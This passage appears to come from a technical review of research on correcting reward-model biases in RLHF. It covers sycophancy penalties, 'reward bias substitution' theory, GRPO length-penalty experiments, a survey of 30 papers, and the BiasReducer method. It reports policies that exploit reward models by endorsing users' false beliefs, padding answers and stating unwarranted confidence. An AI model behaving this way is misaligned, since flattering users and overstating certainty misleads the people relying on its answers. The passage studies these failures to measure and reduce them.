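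E_π\*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, e^(r/β)) / E_ref[e^(r/β)].

The behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it have a higher average e^(r/β) than the others. When optimization is weak, this is roughly a comparison of average scores. When it is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. In the example, where β = 1, correct answers average 2 points and wrong ones 0.15, but the average of e^r is 7.4 for correct answers and 11.1 for wrong ones, so correct answers become rarer. The formula for best-of-N is similar, but replaces the exponential with the quantile of the response's score raised to the power N − 1.

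Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so an average over all prompts would hide the problem.

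The theory also connects the bias to annotators' choices. If those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response are positive. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from every response that endorses a false belief:

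λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) for agreeing and correcting responses. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this penalty yields the one closest to the ordinary optimum in KL divergence. They have not tested it in training.

The same formula can set a penalty for wrong answers in the padding example. Subtracting 0.40 from each wrong answer's score would keep accuracy at 60%. But 36% of all answers would still be padded, up from 1%, because the penalty targets only wrong answers.

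### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for a correction of one reward bias that shifts optimization pressure onto other, correlated features. As a precedent, they cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which found that suppressing one shortcut can make an image classifier rely more on others. Test images can reveal the increased reliance if the other shortcuts vary among them. With a reward model, however, the other features can gain influence over the policy even if the scores depend on them exactly as before.

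A typical correction shows why. The developer fits the score r as a weighted sum of features φ₁, …, φ_K on an audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used for measurement. If gᵢ is the fitted weight on the unwanted feature, the corrected reward is

r′ = r − gᵢφᵢ.

Repeating the fit on the same responses gives φᵢ a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction passes this test by construction. The policy's behavior, however, depends on how the features correlate in its own responses.

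Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcome by comparing the policy π that is optimal for the original reward with the policy π′ that is optimal for the corrected reward. They measure the change in average true reward, ΔJ, and the change in the average of each of the other spurious features, Δⱼ.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one other spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
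| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### Identical test scores, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed distribution can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Their proof uses three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and correctness. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the true reward is correctness alone. The reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution in which each feature has mean 0 and variance 1.

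Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence in the policy's responses, and σ the correlation between length and correctness. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. With β = 1, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −ρ and the true reward by −σ. The table gives these changes for four reference policies.

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
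|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same learned reward, correction, true reward and audit distribution. Any score calculated from the audit distribution, including accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench, is therefore the same in every row, even if the calculation uses the true reward.

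Confidence rises here because longer responses are less confident, so removing the reward for length also removes an incentive to hedge. If longer responses were more confident, the same correction would lower confidence. The taxonomy would also count that drop as redirection, although a developer might welcome it.

The theorem shows that the four outcomes can share the same test scores, but not how often this happens in practice. It also assumes that the audit distribution stays fixed while the reference policy changes. If the test responses came from the reference policy and their true rewards were known, one could predict the result by weighting each response to a prompt by e^(r/β). But rare responses can dominate this estimate. In the padding example, one answer in 100 accounts for almost half of what the trained policy writes, and a small sample could easily miss it.

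The choice of audit data can also change the correction. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a reward that curved upwards with the targeted feature. When the audit responses had an average amount of the feature, the fitted weight was +1.0, and removing it lowered the true reward by 0.10. When they had 1.5 standard deviations less, the fitted weight was −1.4, so removing it added a bonus for the feature and raised the true reward by 0.14.

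### Measuring the optimized policies

A second theorem shows that measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature under both π and π′ is enough to assign the correct outcome. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, which is by the changes in these quantities from π to π′. The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature is an exact combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues extend the result to DPO.

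The test also requires a list of the spurious features and a measure of the true reward. Nobody can list every spurious feature, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that when the test finds no substitution, it shows only that none occurred among the measured features. This makes it more important to measure the true reward well. If the true reward clearly rises, the policy is better on balance, even if an unlisted feature has changed. But if a biased judge is used to estimate the true reward, the unlisted feature may be what raises the judge's scores.

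Sampling error is another difficulty, because no measured change is exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it lies within the margin of error. Margins are wider in small studies, so other features are more likely to count as "unchanged" in a small study than in a large one. Showing that a change is too small to matter would take a stricter test.

They recommend optimizing at least two reference policies from different model families against the corrected reward, using best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run. They then recommend reporting length, confidence, sycophancy, correctness, and the size of the scores before and after correction. To diagnose a fall in true reward, they suggest subtracting only a fraction of the fitted term. If some fraction improves the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful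 information.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
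| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the shifts.

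Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, in which optimization pressure moves from length to confidence. They argue that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the lack of hedging as confidence. The classification fits their definition, since confidence changed and accuracy fell. But accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. If both figures refer to the same questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a shift in optimization pressure.

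The experiment also did not fit the penalty to a measured bias. The RM-Bench results suggest that this reward model had a relatively weak preference for longer responses, so there was little to correct. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that response length and a multiple-choice test would not reveal, but not that a smaller, fitted correction would do the same.

Correlations between features also don't reliably predict which features will change during optimization. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers were at fault, according to other users. After adjusting for model and prompt, responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty should therefore increase sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

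### Length calibration and linear probes under best-of-N

Two published corrections adjust a reward model's output without changing its training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses LOESS, a local regression method, to fit a smooth curve to the scores as a function of length, then subtracts that curve from the scores. *One Bias After Another* uses a linear probe to find a direction in the network's internal representation that tracks a feature, then removes that direction's contribution to the score. Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the probe method, tested both corrections with five reward models and best-of-N selection.

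On prompts from AlpacaEval, calibration lowered the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Both figures pool responses to different prompts, as PRISM's correlation penalty does. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and calibration did much worse within prompts. For the four state-of-the-art reward models, the within-prompt correlation became negative, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the within-prompt correlation ended up positive for all five models and stronger than before for the four state-of-the-art ones.

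The effects on quality were mixed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its starting level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the losses were larger than the margin of error. The linear probe did better, with gains for four of the five reward models. Other features were not measured, so the losses could reflect either overcorrection or harmful substitution.

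### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify a success.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward falls in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rises for the optimized policy, but other spurious features are not tracked | 12 |
| No measurement of true reward for the optimized policy | 13 |

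Two of the five works with a fall are the re-tested methods, whose losses appeared only in the re-test. The other three are Singhal and colleagues' study of length in RLHF, Park and colleagues' length-regularized DPO, and *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the correction for length bias. Lamparth and colleagues read the results for length balancing as consistent with overcorrection, but they cannot rule out harmful substitution because nobody measured other features. A fall in any one setting places a work in this group, so Singhal and colleagues' study is included even though its balancing did well on Stack.

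The twelve works with gains are the best evidence against the survey's pessimistic conclusions. Their corrected rewards improved policies by some measure of quality, which a fixed test set cannot show. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless hold that success, contaminated success and harmful substitution all remain possible in these works. Harmful substitution requires the true reward to fall, so it is possible only if measured quality rose while the true reward fell.

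A language-model judge or a quick human comparison can mistake style for quality. A judge biased toward confident answers would have rated the overconfident GRPO policy too highly, and none of the 30 works measured the optimized policy's confidence. Win rates such as those Shen and colleagues reported for their product of experts are therefore real but incomplete evidence. Accuracy on questions with known answers is harder to mistake for style, but it covers only part of what people want from a response.

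### BiasReducer

*BiasReducer*, a September 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, comes closer to the recommended test. Its method changes only the weight vector w that turns the network's internal representation h into a score. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. An encoder, trained on natural differences between responses and on controlled rewrites, learns a number zₐ that tracks each attribute a. The edit is

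w′ = w − λ [(w·Cₐ)/(Cₐ·Cₐ)] Cₐ, where Cₐ = Cov(h, zₐ).

At λ = 1, the new score has no linear correlation with zₐ. For each attribute, the method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes without preference labels, using how strongly the scores depend on each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. The stronger variant combines up to four edits.

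Averaged over five reward models, this variant raised accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. Fine-tuning with a version of *RRM* reached 56.7% and 37.6%. But in every Arena-StyleConflict pair, the response people rejected is at least 1.3 times as long as the other, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. Liu and colleagues report no results on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, which would show whether the edits had created a bias against length.

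The edit can reverse the sign of a correlation instead of removing it, because its strength, λ, can be as high as 2. For one reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, the method chose λ = 1.5 for length, which is high enough to cause this reversal.

Policy results are a better check on a debiased reward. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train one policy on the original scores of RM-Mistral-7B and another on the edited scores, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the policies' responses to 100 new prompts.

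| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 words |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 words |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 words |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 words |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 words |
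| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 words |

The edited reward prevented most of the growth in length for Qwen and all of it for Llama, with no clear loss of quality. In best-of-N selection with 16, 64 or 256 candidates, it lowered the share of verbose responses by 6 to 15 percentage points, and judged quality stayed the same or rose slightly.

These experiments meet several of Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations by measuring optimized policies, using two model families, and tracking sycophancy as well as length. The evidence is still thin because the experiments used only one reward model, and the differences in sycophancy were only four and eight responses out of 100. A single judge rated quality, and there was no separate test of factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues also asked the judge whether each response was more confident than its evidence allowed, a problem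 close to the one in the GRPO experiment with the length penalty, but they did not publish the judge's answers.
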